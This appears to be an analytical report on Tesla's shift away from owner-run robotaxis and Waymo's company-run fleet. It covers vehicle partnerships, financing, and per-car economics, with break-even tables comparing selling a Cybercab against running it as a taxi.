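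On the earnings call of 21 October, Tesla's executives described private sales differently. Lars Moravy, the vice-president of engineering, said Tesla would "start small" in 2026, learn from the first deliveries and then "continue to scale". He expected Tesla to eventually deliver mainly autonomous vehicles to customers, starting with the Cybercab (full answer in Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Musk then added that Tesla would own most Cybercabs and offer them as "transport as a service". He said the Model 3, the Model Y and the coming Roadster sports car would be "more the cars you want to own" (quoted in Hogan, *'End Of The Year'*).

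Tesla also gave a new date for the software the plan depends on. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said the system running in its robotaxis would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", meaning the spring of 2027. By Tesla's own schedule, no ordinary Tesla can work as a driverless taxi in 2026, so Musk's July 2025 prediction of "confidently next year" will be wrong for the cars he was talking about.

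The Cybercab was the only remaining way to keep Musk's promise of cars that earn money for their owners, because it already drives itself. In November, Tesla ruled out this option too in its terms of sale.

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and more at some point in 2027. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that the software for owners to rescue a stuck car was unfinished, and that Musk expected it within a week or two.

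Musk told an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab that "the taxi life is a hard life" and that passengers do "unspeakable things" in the cars. He still thought it important to let people "share in the economics" of a driverless fleet, according to Pappas (2026), in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*. Another investor asked whether Tesla would offer commercial insurance to Cybercab owners and fleet operators. Musk replied that the focus for now was on expanding the service with as few injuries as possible, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026) relays from CNBC. Owners would need such insurance before carrying paying passengers, so the lack of an answer suggests that the scheme is not close to starting.

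Musk again described the future network as a mixture of Uber and Airbnb and gave no start date, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) also notes. In July 2025, he had named a year for the start.

### Whether any private owner has earned fares

No private owner appears to have profited from FSD in the way Tesla promised. Electrek wrote in September 2026 that none had yet, and nothing since then has opened a way to do it. Ordinary Teslas still need a driver, and no private buyer appears to have received a Cybercab yet. Some people drive for Uber in a Tesla with FSD (Supervised) switched on, but they are still working as drivers.

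Tesla could be running a small private trial, but it seems unlikely to have kept one quiet, since publicizing the first payment to an owner would be good advertising.

### A plan abandoned, or a plan in stages

The case that Tesla has abandoned the plan rests mainly on who supplies the cars. In 2016 and 2018 the plan was for customers to supply most of the fleet and Tesla the rest. In October 2026 Musk reversed this for the Cybercab, the model Tesla expects to build in the largest numbers. Mehrotra (2026) drew the obvious conclusion the next day in *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one*. Moravy had already told investors to think of the company as moving towards transport as a service, on the same January call on which Musk talked about getting paid to own a Tesla.

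Tesla also has a motive to keep its cars, and the motive grows stronger as the profit forecast for owners rises. If a car that sells for $30,000 could make $30,000 a year in profit, Tesla would do much better to keep it. Musk seems to have recognized this, since Electrek recalls him saying that Tesla would stop selling cars once it had solved autonomy.

After ten years, Tesla has not published a firm split of the fares between itself and car owners, and Musk has given only loose estimates of its share. Tesla also has not told owners who would clean the car between passengers. A company that meant to open such a scheme soon would probably have settled some of these details by now.

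Those who think Tesla is introducing the plan in stages can point out that Musk described the order in advance. In July 2025 he said the service had to work with Tesla's own cars before it took in anyone else's, and Tesla has been following that order. Moravy's October answer also fits it. The order is sensible because Tesla can find and fix a fault more easily in a car it owns than in someone else's.

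The ban on earning is weaker evidence than it seems that Tesla has abandoned the plan. Tesla also restricted paid work to its own network in 2016, when it was promoting owner income as strongly as it ever has, and the current terms let it permit such work later. Musk's October remarks were about the Cybercab. He included the Model 3 and Model Y among the cars people would want to own, and Hogan thinks those models may still join the network if Tesla's software becomes good enough.

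Tesla also has a financial reason to go through with the plan. Taneja expected capital spending of more than $20 billion in 2026, including on factories, computing and the robotaxi fleet. Tesla does not have to finance the cars that customers pay for, and the September form suggests that the company is aware of this advantage.

One weakness of the view that Tesla is carrying out the plan in stages is that it can explain any delay. In 2019 and again in 2025, Musk said owner income was a year away, and someone who held this view could have explained both misses in the same way. The view deserves some credit now because Tesla has cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which it did not have when it missed the 2020 deadline.

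On balance, Tesla has dropped its 2016 plan for owners to supply most of the fleet, at least for the Cybercab. A smaller version, in which some owners of other Teslas lend their cars to a network that Tesla dominates, is still possible, and Musk still says he wants it. If driverless software reaches customers' cars by spring 2027 and Tesla publishes terms for lending them, including a fare split and insurance, the view that Tesla is carrying out the plan in stages will look much stronger. If the software arrives without those terms, it will be hard to keep blaming the technology for the delay.

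## Waymo's reasons for running its own fleet

Tesla told customers for ten years that they would supply the taxis, but it now plans to keep most of its Cybercabs. Waymo runs its own service, though its parent company, Alphabet, has avoided committing to that permanently. On Alphabet's April 2025 earnings call, the analyst Mark Mahaney asked whether Waymo would end up licensing its technology or running its own ride-hailing and delivery business. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, did not choose between them, saying that Waymo was focused on "building the world's best driver" and that doing this well would leave several business models open (Alphabet, *2025 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2025).

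Waymo calls the sensors, computers and software in each car the Waymo Driver. Most of what the company publishes is about making the Driver safe, and it seldom discusses who should own the car. Its reasons for keeping the cars come mainly from what it says about equipping, testing and improving them.

### What Waymo gains by keeping the cars

Waymo decides what equipment each car carries. Its cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. Lidar captures the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software,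 said the company's models could see far better with all three than with one or more missing.

A taxi company can spread the cost of this equipment over thousands of trips. It can also take a car off the road the day a sensor fails, while a private owner might put off the repair for a month. The company can also introduce a new generation of equipment when it likes. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, was the first with the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Tesla, by contrast, has yet to say what it will do for owners of cars with its old Hardware 3 computer.

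This argument is stronger on upkeep than on equipment. A carmaker such as Toyota could sell a family car with lidar on the roof, and the lidar would work as well as it does on a taxi. It would be harder to make sure that a hundred thousand households keep their lidar clean and aligned.

Running the service also lets Waymo offer only the trips it thinks its software can handle. It maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. The car then uses the map alongside its sensors, which leaves more of its computing power for whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

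Waymo opens each place in stages. In October 2026 its Las Vegas service covered just 24 square miles, and Waymo offered airport trips to existing riders before letting in more people. That month it also let anyone book a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had carried hundreds of thousands of riders earlier in the year. Waymo likewise began road testing a new version of the Ojai first, with passenger service in three cities to follow.

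If a road is too difficult, Waymo can decline the trip, and the passenger can take another taxi. Someone who has paid for the car has more reason to be annoyed. But the Cybercab shows that a company can sell a car and still confine it to a service area, so Waymo does not strictly need to keep its cars to limit where they drive. Keeping them spares customers from paying $29,990 for a car that may not go where they want. Waymo can still misjudge which roads are ready, as it did when cars under its control drove into road works on California's freeways.

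Waymo also gains by learning from its trips. Its post describes a loop that starts with the Waymo Critic, an AI system that checks the driving for mistakes, from breaking a traffic law to braking uncomfortably. Riders and residents also report problems. Other software labels the relevant recordings, and Waymo uses them to retrain its driving models. The company tests the retrained models in simulation and puts them through a safety review before installing them in the cars.

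The simulation has to be interactive because replaying a recording of a near miss is of limited use. If the software brakes earlier than it did on the day, the other cars in the recording don't respond. Waymo's simulator makes the surrounding traffic react to such changes.

All this requires a lot of driving. Lambert reports that Waymo's cars covered 50.7 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026. Ownership matters less here than in the other parts of the loop, because Tesla also collects data from cars it has sold. But Waymo's own fleet gives it recordings from identical sets of sensors, in cars where nobody was ready to take over.

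Fares are probably the first reason an outsider would think of, though Waymo talks about them least in its public case. A taxi company earns money for as long as a car keeps running, whereas a carmaker is normally paid once. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to a company statement quoted in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Fares have not yet made Waymo profitable, and they depend on having many passengers close together. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has acknowledged that keeping taxis on standby probably makes no sense where trips are sparse.

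### Who builds, equips and looks after the cars

Waymo buys its vehicles from established carmakers and installs its self-driving system in them, either at its own plant or, increasingly, at the carmakers' plants. *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership* (Herger, 2026) lists three current models and one upcoming model.

| Vehicle | Who builds it | How it gets the Waymo Driver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
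| Jaguar I-Pace | Jaguar | As a retrofit to a finished car | Carries paying passengers |
| Ojai | Zeekr, part of the Chinese carmaker Geely | At Waymo's plant in Mesa, Arizona | Public rides announced in May 2026 |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Hyundai, in Georgia | Built in, under the 2024 plan | On Herger's list of current models |
| Toyota bZ4X | Toyota, in Japan | At the Toyota plant that builds the car | Testing in Japan due in 2027 |

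The Ojai is a four-seat minivan that Waymo and Zeekr developed for taxi work under a partnership that began in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). The Jaguar is an ordinary luxury car with equipment added. Fortune (2024) reported that the Hyundais would come from the factory with the technology built in. The Hyundai's role in the service is less clear, because a Waymo filing to the California Public Utilities Commission names only the Jaguar and the Ojai as vehicles for paid driverless rides in that state.

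Partners also do much of the daily work. Pichai told investors in 2025 that "we can't possibly do it all ourselves", citing Moove, which had agreed to maintain Waymo's cars and handle related operations in Phoenix and Miami. Waymo chose to sell rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app. Under the arrangement they announced in 2024, Uber finds the passengers and handles cleaning, repairs and depots, while Waymo remains responsible for the driving system and roadside assistance.

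A passenger in Austin books through Uber and rides in a Jaguar that Uber arranges to have cleaned and Waymo drives. Uber could not run the same service without Waymo. If Uber dropped out, Waymo would need another way to reach passengers and look after the cars, but the cars could still drive.

Legal title to the cars is harder to establish. In its filing, Waymo describes the cars as its own fleet and itself as the authorised carrier, the company permitted to transport passengers for money. But a carrier can lease its vehicles or pledge them to a lender. Waymo probably owns most of its cars, but its statements about partners concern who does the work and don't rule out somebody else financing some of the vehicles.

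"Company-run" is therefore a safer description than "company-owned". CBT News' *Waymo moves beyond fleets with Toyota self-driving car partnership* described the company in 2025 as having focused exclusively on fleet-based robotaxi services, and these are still all the public can buy from it. But "fleet-only" is slightly inaccurate too, because Waymo leaves much of the fleet work to others and has been talking about private cars since at least April 2025.

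### The "false summit" argument

In its August 2026 post, Waymo used the term "false summit" for the idea of improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver. Walkers use the term for a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until they reach it and see more mountain behind. The post does not name Tesla, but Tesla takes this approach with FSD, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the post as a direct rebuke.

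Waymo thinks that a driving system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the driving. Suppose a supervised car approaches a lorry parked at an odd angle, and its driver takes the wheel two seconds before anything happens. The recording shows that the driver was uneasy, but not whether the car would have stopped, squeezed past or hit the lorry. Waymo thinks that people and simulations can smooth over such situations without anyone noticing. It therefore wants a system designed for driverless use from the start, tested on closed courses and then improved through miles with nobody at the wheel.

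Waymo also objects to the kind of software Tesla uses. In a pure "end-to-end" system, one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, which makes it hard to see why the car did what it did. Waymo has itself moved towards fewer, larger models, but a separate onboard system checks each planned path against traffic law and the limits of physics, and can block an unsafe one. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He pointed out that the best AI models still make things up, and that a driving error can't be undone by trying again.

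Tesla does not appear to have answered the post directly. It has long argued that its customers supply data on a scale Waymo cannot match. In 2016 Tesla's cars were already logging about 21 million miles a week, more than five times what Waymo's driverless cars averaged in the spring of 2026, and Tesla has sold many more cars since. A larger fleet encounters rare events more often, so Tesla should have far more examples of them.

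Tesla's hardware is also cheap because it uses cameras instead of lidar, and Tesla's customers have already paid for the equipment in their cars. Waymo has to equip every car in its fleet at its own expense.

This dispute is hard to judge by mileage because the two companies are counting different things. Supervised miles help a company find unusual situations and learn how people drive through them, but they are poor evidence of how the car would perform unsupervised unless the drivers hardly ever have to step in. If drivers intervened once every few hundred miles over a million miles, Tesla would learn a great deal about what to fix but rather little about whether the car was safe without them.

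Tesla's best reply is that its robotaxis now carry passengers without a monitor. Their software grew out of driver assistance, so Waymo would be wrong if it meant that this route could never lead to a driverless car. On the other hand, Tesla did not get there by updating customers' cars and letting them go. It put the software in cars it controlled, kept them to small areas, had monitors ride along, and only then took the monitors out. This looks quite a lot like what Waymo recommends. (Waymo uses supervised miles too, for instance in its freeway testing.)

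According to Self Driving Cars 360, Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana credits the company's mix of sensors with letting it remove the human driver in October 2020, nearly five years before Tesla's robotaxi service began. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because the analysis compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, it supports Waymo's method but is not evidence against Tesla's.

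Waymo also has an interest in the outcome because, as Axios notes, the safety standards it wants regulators and the rest of the industry to adopt would favour a company with years of driverless testing. That is a reason to discount its argument somewhat, though not to dismiss it. A better test will come in the spring of 2027, when Tesla expects to bring its robotaxi software to customers' cars. If ordinary Model Ys can then drive safely with nobody watching, on roads Tesla has not specially prepared for, Tesla's goal was achievable.

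### The cost of growing this way

The main objection to Waymo's approach is that it needs a great deal of money and has to expand one city at a time. Somebody has to pay for each additional car before it earns a fare, whereas a carmaker that sells its vehicles gets the money up front.

Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026. Its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) identifies Alphabet as its majority investor. In October, Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. It intends to use part of the loan to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). That means adding more than 1,100 vehicles a month for over a year.

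The loan was expensive. Dina (2026) notes in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* that its reported interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. On $5 billion, that margin alone costs about $262 million a year. When Waymo was still seeking $2 billion to $3 billion, a source told the credit-news service Octus that even a loan of that size would be among the largest such deals for a company with negative earnings.

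Waymo responds to the objection about money by saying that it can raise what it needs. The company presents the loan as an addition to shareholders' investment, and its finance chief, Steve Fieler, said it would provide "long-term flexibility to execute with speed" (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). The lenders were willing to put in more than Waymo first sought, which suggests confidence in the business, but the objection remains because Waymo will still depend on other people's money until its fares cover its costs. Hong points out that Alphabet's shareholders had just reacted badly to how much the company was spending.

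Waymo has a better answer on speed, and it is no longer fair to say that it expands one city at a time. Mawakana was asked about growth in February, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that the company can in some cases go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months. It takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and ten by late March. It opened in its 15th US city in September, according to Browning, although some counts in November were still 13. It also enlarged its zones in five cities in a single week in October.

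Waymo's expansion is still slow in some places, such as Toronto, where it is preparing to open but hopes to carry its first riders only in 2028. Mawakana's target of more than 1 million paid US rides a week by the end of 2026 looks demanding. The company had reached 500,000 by late March. California accounted for about 357,000 a week in September, and a little over half of Waymo's driverless miles through June had been in that state. If rides split the same way, the national total in September was around 650,000 a week, or somewhat more if newer cities had reduced California's share. To meet the target from there, Waymo would have needed to increase weekly rides by about half in three months.

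The objection is hardest to answer outside cities. More money and faster mapping would not help much in a county where people live miles apart, because a taxi there would be empty most of the day. Waymo does not really dispute this, and its executives suggest that people in such places should have their own driverless cars.

### Waymo's plans for private cars

The American Bazaar (2026) reported in March that Dolgov made this suggestion in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Dolgov expected the technology in Waymo's taxis to "eventually" reach personal cars as well, on what he called a "path of convergence", but he gave no date.

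In April 2025, Waymo and Toyota announced a preliminary agreement to explore working together on a new vehicle platform for autonomous driving. They would also look at how Waymo's technology could improve Toyota's next generation of personally owned cars. Waymo (2025) said it was building a driver that could eventually work in different vehicles and businesses, and that it would begin to incorporate "aspects of its technology" for private cars. That wording could cover anything from full self-driving to better emergency braking. The agreement mentions driver assistance as well as automated driving, so Waymo has no objection to selling driver assistance, even though it rejects that technology as a route to full autonomy.

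Pichai was just as cautious on that month's earnings call, where he spoke of "future optionality around personal ownership", meaning that Waymo might offer it one day.

Eighteen months later, the partnership's plans for taxis had become much more definite. On 30 October 2026, the companies announced that Toyota would build bZ4X robotaxis at its Takaoka plant and install Waymo's equipment there. They plan to start testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and to bring them to the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in later years. On private cars, Toyota (2026) said only that the two companies would "continue to explore" the technology. They named no model, price or date.

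Waymo is clearly in no hurry to put its system in privately owned cars. Still, the taxi deal may bring such a car closer than the announcement suggests. Before a carmaker could sell cars with the Waymo Driver in large numbers, it would have to learn to install the system at its own factory. Toyota will now practice this on vehicles that Waymo's service maintains.

If Waymo does go ahead with private cars, the two companies will differ partly in the order of their steps. Tesla sold cars with driver assistance first, then built a driverless fleet, and is now trying to sell a few driverless cars. Waymo started with the driverless fleet and would move to private cars afterwards. In November 2026 Tesla was ahead on private driverless cars, with a price and a delivery month, while Waymo had an agreement to keep exploring the idea.

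A private car with Waymo's technology could also be a rather different purchase from a Cybercab. Toyota would presumably build and sell it, and Waymo would supply the driver, so the buyer would depend on two companies. Because Waymo relies on detailed maps, it would probably limit where the car could drive itself, at least at first, and somebody would have to pay to keep those maps current. But a Toyota could keep its steering wheel, so its owner could take over at the edge of the mapped area. That would make the car far more useful in the thinly populated places Dolgov had in mind.

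## Money per car: a sale with a subscription against years of fares

Tesla can earn money from a Cybercab by selling it and collecting a monthly fee, or by keeping it and collecting fares. Waymo has only collected fares. Neither company publishes per-car accounts, so a comparison has to combine reported figures with assumptions, and the result depends heavily on some of those assumptions.

### What the buyer pays per mile

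The purchase price includes the first month of the Autonomy Subscription, so ten years of ownership mean 119 further payments:

Ten-year cost = $29,990 + 119 × monthly fee

The total is $65,571 at the current $299 a month and $43,675 at the $115 that Musk has suggested. Both figures leave out sales tax, insurance, electricity, parking and loan interest. They are also based on a fee that never changes and a car that is worth nothing after ten years. The assumption about the car's value is pessimistic for most cars, but perhaps not for one that the owner needs permission to sell.

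| Cost per mile over ten years | 12,000 miles a year | 6,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercab at $299 a month | 55 cents | $1.09 |
| Cybercab at $115 a month | 36 cents | 73 cents |
| Ordinary small car | 30 cents | 50 cents |

The figures for the small car assume a price of $24,000 and 10 cents a mile for servicing and tyres. The Cybercab's $299 fee covers both servicing and tyres. If Tesla cut that fee to $115 and charged the same 10 cents a mile for them separately, the Cybercab would cost 46 cents a mile at the higher mileage and 83 cents at the lower.

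At 12,000 miles a year, a Cybercab at the current fee costs about $3,000 a year more than the small car. For someone who would otherwise drive an hour a day, that is about $8 for each hour of not driving, which many people would happily pay. But a Cybercab may drive closer to 6,000 miles a year, because it cannot leave its service area and its owner needs another way to make longer trips. At that mileage, it costs more than twice as much per mile as the small car.

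People who can't drive, or don't want to own an ordinary car, would compare the Cybercab with taxi fares instead. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives average San Francisco fares from a survey by the ride-price company Obi: $8.17 for Tesla, $15.47 for Lyft, $17.47 for Uber and $19.69 for Waymo. Tesla's fares came to $1.99 a kilometre, or about $3.20 a mile. Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising its rides, so $3.20 may be a low figure for the comparison.

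If insurance, electricity and parking add $2,000 a year to the cost of owning a Cybercab, the owner pays about $8,560 a year in all, which would buy roughly 2,700 miles of Tesla rides at the San Francisco fare. Someone who travels more than about 50 miles a week inside a service area would therefore save money by buying. If fares fell to $1.50 a mile, buying would save money only for someone who travels more than about 110 miles a week.

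### What Tesla earns from a sale

For each car it sells, Tesla gets:

Seller's profit = price − cost of building the car + monthly fees − cost of upkeep and support

The price and the subscription fee are public, but the costs of building and supporting each car are not. If a Cybercab costs $25,000 to build, and Tesla spends $1,500 a year on its tyres, servicing, data connection and remote help, Tesla would make $4,990 on the sale. The 119 subscription payments would bring in $35,581, and upkeep and support would cost $15,000. Tesla's total profit would be about $25,600 over ten years, with four-fifths of it coming from the subscription.

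The $115 monthly fee looks odd because it would bring in $1,380 a year, less than the $1,500 Tesla is assumed to spend on looking after the car.

### What a robotaxi costs and earns

A company that keeps its cars has a different sum to do:

Yearly contribution = fare × paid miles − running cost × all miles − fixed cost

"Contribution" here means what one car earns towards its own purchase price and the company's general costs, such as research. Paid miles are those with a passenger on board. The running cost applies to every mile, because an empty car still uses electricity and wears out its tyres. Insurance and depot parking are fixed costs, which the company pays however little the car is used.

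A Jaguar, one of Waymo's older cars, costs about $175,000 ($75,000 for the car and $100,000 for sensors and computers), according to om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026), which attributes the figures to Dmitri Dolgov. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), whose author worked at Waymo in 2019 and 2020, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

The newer Ojai is much cheaper, though sources disagree about how much. FutureSearch puts the base vehicle at around $32,000, and Electrek reports that the sixth-generation driving equipment should add less than $20,000, for a total of about $52,000 at most. But according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, the Ojai costs roughly $75,000 less than the Jaguar, which implies a cost of about $100,000.

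Import duty could explain most of the gap. FutureSearch mentions an effective duty of nearly 127 per cent on the Chinese-built vehicles. If the $32,000 is the price before duty, the duty adds about $41,000 and the finished car costs around $93,000.

The cars' use is better documented, at least in California. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the companies' filings to the state, lists 1.35 million Waymo trips there in June 2026. Passengers rode an average of 3.9 miles per trip and were on board for 58 per cent of all the miles driven. The filings for 2026 are partly redacted, so the totals may be a little low, but the ratios should be close.

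Waymo earns nothing on some passenger miles. It charged a fare for about 95.5 per cent of its California trips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*.

The share of miles driven with a passenger has improved slowly. Abdelhalim studied the same filings from August 2023 to December 2025 in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* and found that the share rose from 36 per cent in the first month to between 55 and 57 per cent in mid-2025, then stayed in that range for the rest of the year. By spring 2026 it was 58 or 59 per cent. The time between trips had fallen to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025.

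Waymo's cars do not seem to run much emptier than ordinary Ubers. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that more than 40 per cent of the miles in conventional ride-hailing are also driven without a passenger. But Waymo has to pay for its empty miles itself, while Uber leaves that expense to its drivers. Small fleets tend to drive a larger share of their miles empty. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, made only 13,386 trips in June, and 56.7 per cent of its miles were empty, by Platform Aeronaut's count.

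FutureSearch estimates that each Waymo makes about 20 trips a day, and om.co puts it at 23 to 25. At 20 trips of the California length, a car drives about 78 paid miles and 134 miles in all each day. The battery would allow more, since *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on scheduling electric robotaxis, gives the Jaguar a range of roughly 250 miles, enough for about six hours of continuous city driving. A car that has to return to a depot at a busy hour still loses fares, but on an average day passenger demand seems to limit trips more than charging does.

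Om.co puts Waymo's average fare at about $18, which works out to roughly $4.60 per paid mile. At that fare, a car making 20 trips a day would collect $131,400 a year. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo's ride revenue was about $130 million a quarter and that about 3,600 cars were in use, which gives a similar figure of some $144,000 a year per car.

Running costs are the least certain part. FutureSearch quotes Morgan Stanley's estimates of about $1.40 a mile for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla, and Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* gives the same figures. FutureSearch doesn't specify which costs these include. If $1.40 covers everything except the vehicle and applies to every mile, a Waymo costs about $68,000 a year to run and earns about $63,000 after those costs. A Jaguar would then pay for itself in a little under three years, and an Ojai in between 10 and 19 months. If the $1.40 already includes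 wear on the vehicle, the payback times are shorter.

FutureSearch is more optimistic and suggests that an Ojai could pay for itself in three or four months. This is hard to believe because the calculation uses the $32,000 cost of the base vehicle without the driving equipment, and it builds on a model in which each car makes 30 trips a day, 50% more than Waymo's cars make.

### Waymo's losses

Waymo loses a lot of money, even if each car brings in more than it costs to run. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $7.51 billion in 2025, up from $4.44 billion in 2024, according to Parameter. The 2025 loss included a $2.1 billion charge for employee shares, which FutureSearch links to the rise in Waymo's valuation. Hong reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That brings its loss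 for the first nine months of the year to nearly $6 billion.

FutureSearch expects the division to lose $8.1 billion for the whole year. Even if all of that loss were Waymo's, it would be about $2 million for each of its roughly 4,000 cars, far more than running a taxi could cost. Most of the money must be going to other things, such as engineers, computing, new cities and the division's other businesses.

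At $63,000 each, 4,000 cars would contribute about $250 million a year. The 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would contribute about $1.3 billion, still much less than the division loses. So a car can be profitable while the company that runs it is far from profitable. But Waymo would still need much of the research if it sold its cars, so the losses are poor evidence that selling would be the better business.

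### How busy a Cybercab must be before keeping it pays

Tesla can make the comparison directly, because it could either sell or keep the same car. The example below uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $2.00 per paid mile | Assumption, below San Francisco's $3.20 because fares would probably fall as fleets grow |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 58 per cent | Waymo in California, June 2026 |
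| Running cost of a taxi | 30 cents for every mile | Assumption, for electricity, cleaning, tyres and repairs |
| Fixed cost of a taxi | $15,000 a year | Assumption, for insurance, depot space and remote staff |
| Working life as a taxi | Five years | Assumption |
| Life with a private owner | Ten years, at $299 a month throughout | Current fee, assumed not to change |
| Upkeep and support of a private car | $1,500 a year | Assumption |

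About half of the fixed cost is insurance, which the website Live in the Future puts at $8,000 a year for a robotaxi. Under the combined assumptions, a Cybercab as busy as a Waymo would cost about 71 cents a mile, including the cost of building it. That is reasonably close to Morgan Stanley's figure of 81 cents for Tesla.

If Tesla sells the car, it receives $29,990 and then $35,581 in fees, and spends $15,000 on upkeep and support, which leaves $50,571. This figure excludes the cost of building the car, because Tesla has to build it whether it sells the car or keeps it.

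To match that sum in five years as a taxi, the car has to earn $10,114 a year after fixed and running costs. Its fixed costs are $15,000 a year, so its fares must exceed its running costs by $25,114 a year. Each paid mile brings in $2.00. Only 58 per cent of miles have a passenger, so the car drives 1.72 miles for every paid one, which costs 52 cents and leaves $1.48 towards the $25,114.

Tesla therefore earns more by keeping the car if the car drives more than about 17,000 paid miles a year, or 46 a day. That is 12 trips a day if the trips are as long as Waymo's.

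Waymo's cars manage about 20. A Cybercab that matched them would contribute roughly $27,000 a year, close to the $30,000 that Musk forecast in 2019 for the average robotaxi. Over five years it would contribute about $136,000, nearly three times what Tesla would get by selling it.

Tesla's own cars may not be that busy yet. In their best reported week in October, they drove 558,000 miles without a monitor. If 1,000 cars shared those miles, each drove about 80 miles a day, including empty miles. The number of cars is a guess, based on the roughly 1,300 that a community tracker counted in early December. The break-even point in the example is also about 80 total miles a day, so Tesla's average robotaxi may have been earning about as much as a sale would have. If fewer cars were on the road that week, each drove more, and keeping them would look better.

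### What the answer depends on

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point by very different amounts:

| Change to the example | Paid miles a day needed |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Fare of $3.20 a mile | 26 |
| Fare of $1.50 a mile | 70 |
| Fare of $1.00 a mile | 143 |
| Passenger on board for only 43 per cent of miles | 53 |
| Taxi lasts three years | 59 |
| Taxi lasts eight years | 39 |
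| Fixed cost of $25,000 a year | 65 |
| Private owners pay $115 a month and Tesla still covers upkeep | 38 |

The comparison depends mostly on the fare. At $3.20 a mile, even a taxi that is often idle earns more than a sale does. To match a sale at $1.00 a mile, a car would have to carry passengers nearly twice as many miles as a Waymo does now. That might just be possible, since FutureSearch mentions a theoretical ceiling of about 40 trips a day, but no company should plan on it.

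That is a problem for the argument for keeping cars, because supporters of robotaxis usually expect rides to become very cheap. If several companies compete and fares fall towards the cost of running the cars, passengers will get most of the benefit, and Tesla would have made more money by selling its cars than by keeping them.

A longer working life helps, but even a taxi that lasted forever would need 28 paid miles a day to cover its fixed costs. At 30 paid miles a day, the Cybercab in the example contributes about $1,200 a year. At 78, Waymo's daily figure, it contributes more than 20 times as much. A company that doubles its fleet without finding more passengers could therefore lose most of its profit on each car.

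Empty miles matter less than one might expect, because an electric car with no driver is cheap to move. They matter more when fares are low. At $1.00 a mile, a fleet that ran as empty as Zoox's would need 224 paid miles a day from each car instead of 143. Empty driving also takes up time when the car could be carrying a passenger, and a calculation based only on cost per mile leaves that out.

### Cash now or fares later

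Tesla gets $29,990 at once if it sells a Cybercab, but earns fares gradually if it keeps the car. A Cybercab as busy as a Waymo would bring in more than a sale after about 14 months, and one with 50 paid miles a day would take about three years.

Companies also value money less the later it arrives. If Tesla discounted future income by 10 per cent a year, the break-even point would rise only from 46 to 48 paid miles a day, because a good part of the income from a sale also arrives late, as monthly fees. Keeping cars still ties up cash, which matters more if the company is short of it.

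Selling the car and running it as a taxi differ more in risk than in timing. If a private owner cancelled the subscription after three years, Tesla would still have collected about $36,000 after upkeep, compared with $50,600 from an owner who paid for ten years. The same car run as a taxi might bring in $136,000 over five years if it were as busy as a Waymo, or $6,000 if it carried passengers for only 30 miles a day, and it could also lose money.

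Several things that could push a taxi towards the lower figure are outside the company's control, such as a rival cutting its fares. Waymo's prices in San Francisco fell between Obi's first survey, in June 2025, and January 2026, while Uber and Lyft raised theirs. If Waymo's running cost is $1.40 a mile and 58 per cent of its miles have a passenger, it needs about $2.40 per paid mile to cover that cost. Tesla's fare in San Francisco was only 80 cents above that. If Morgan Stanley is right about the two companies' costs, a price war would hurt Waymo first.

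A regulator can also block some of the most valuable trips. om.co paid $125 for a Waymo freeway ride from San Francisco to Stanford and $85 for one to Millbrae, and calculated that a shift towards longer trips could nearly double Waymo's revenue from the same number of rides. Waymo has not offered freeway rides since November. If a private Cybercab lost freeway access in the same way, its owner would still owe Tesla $299 a month.

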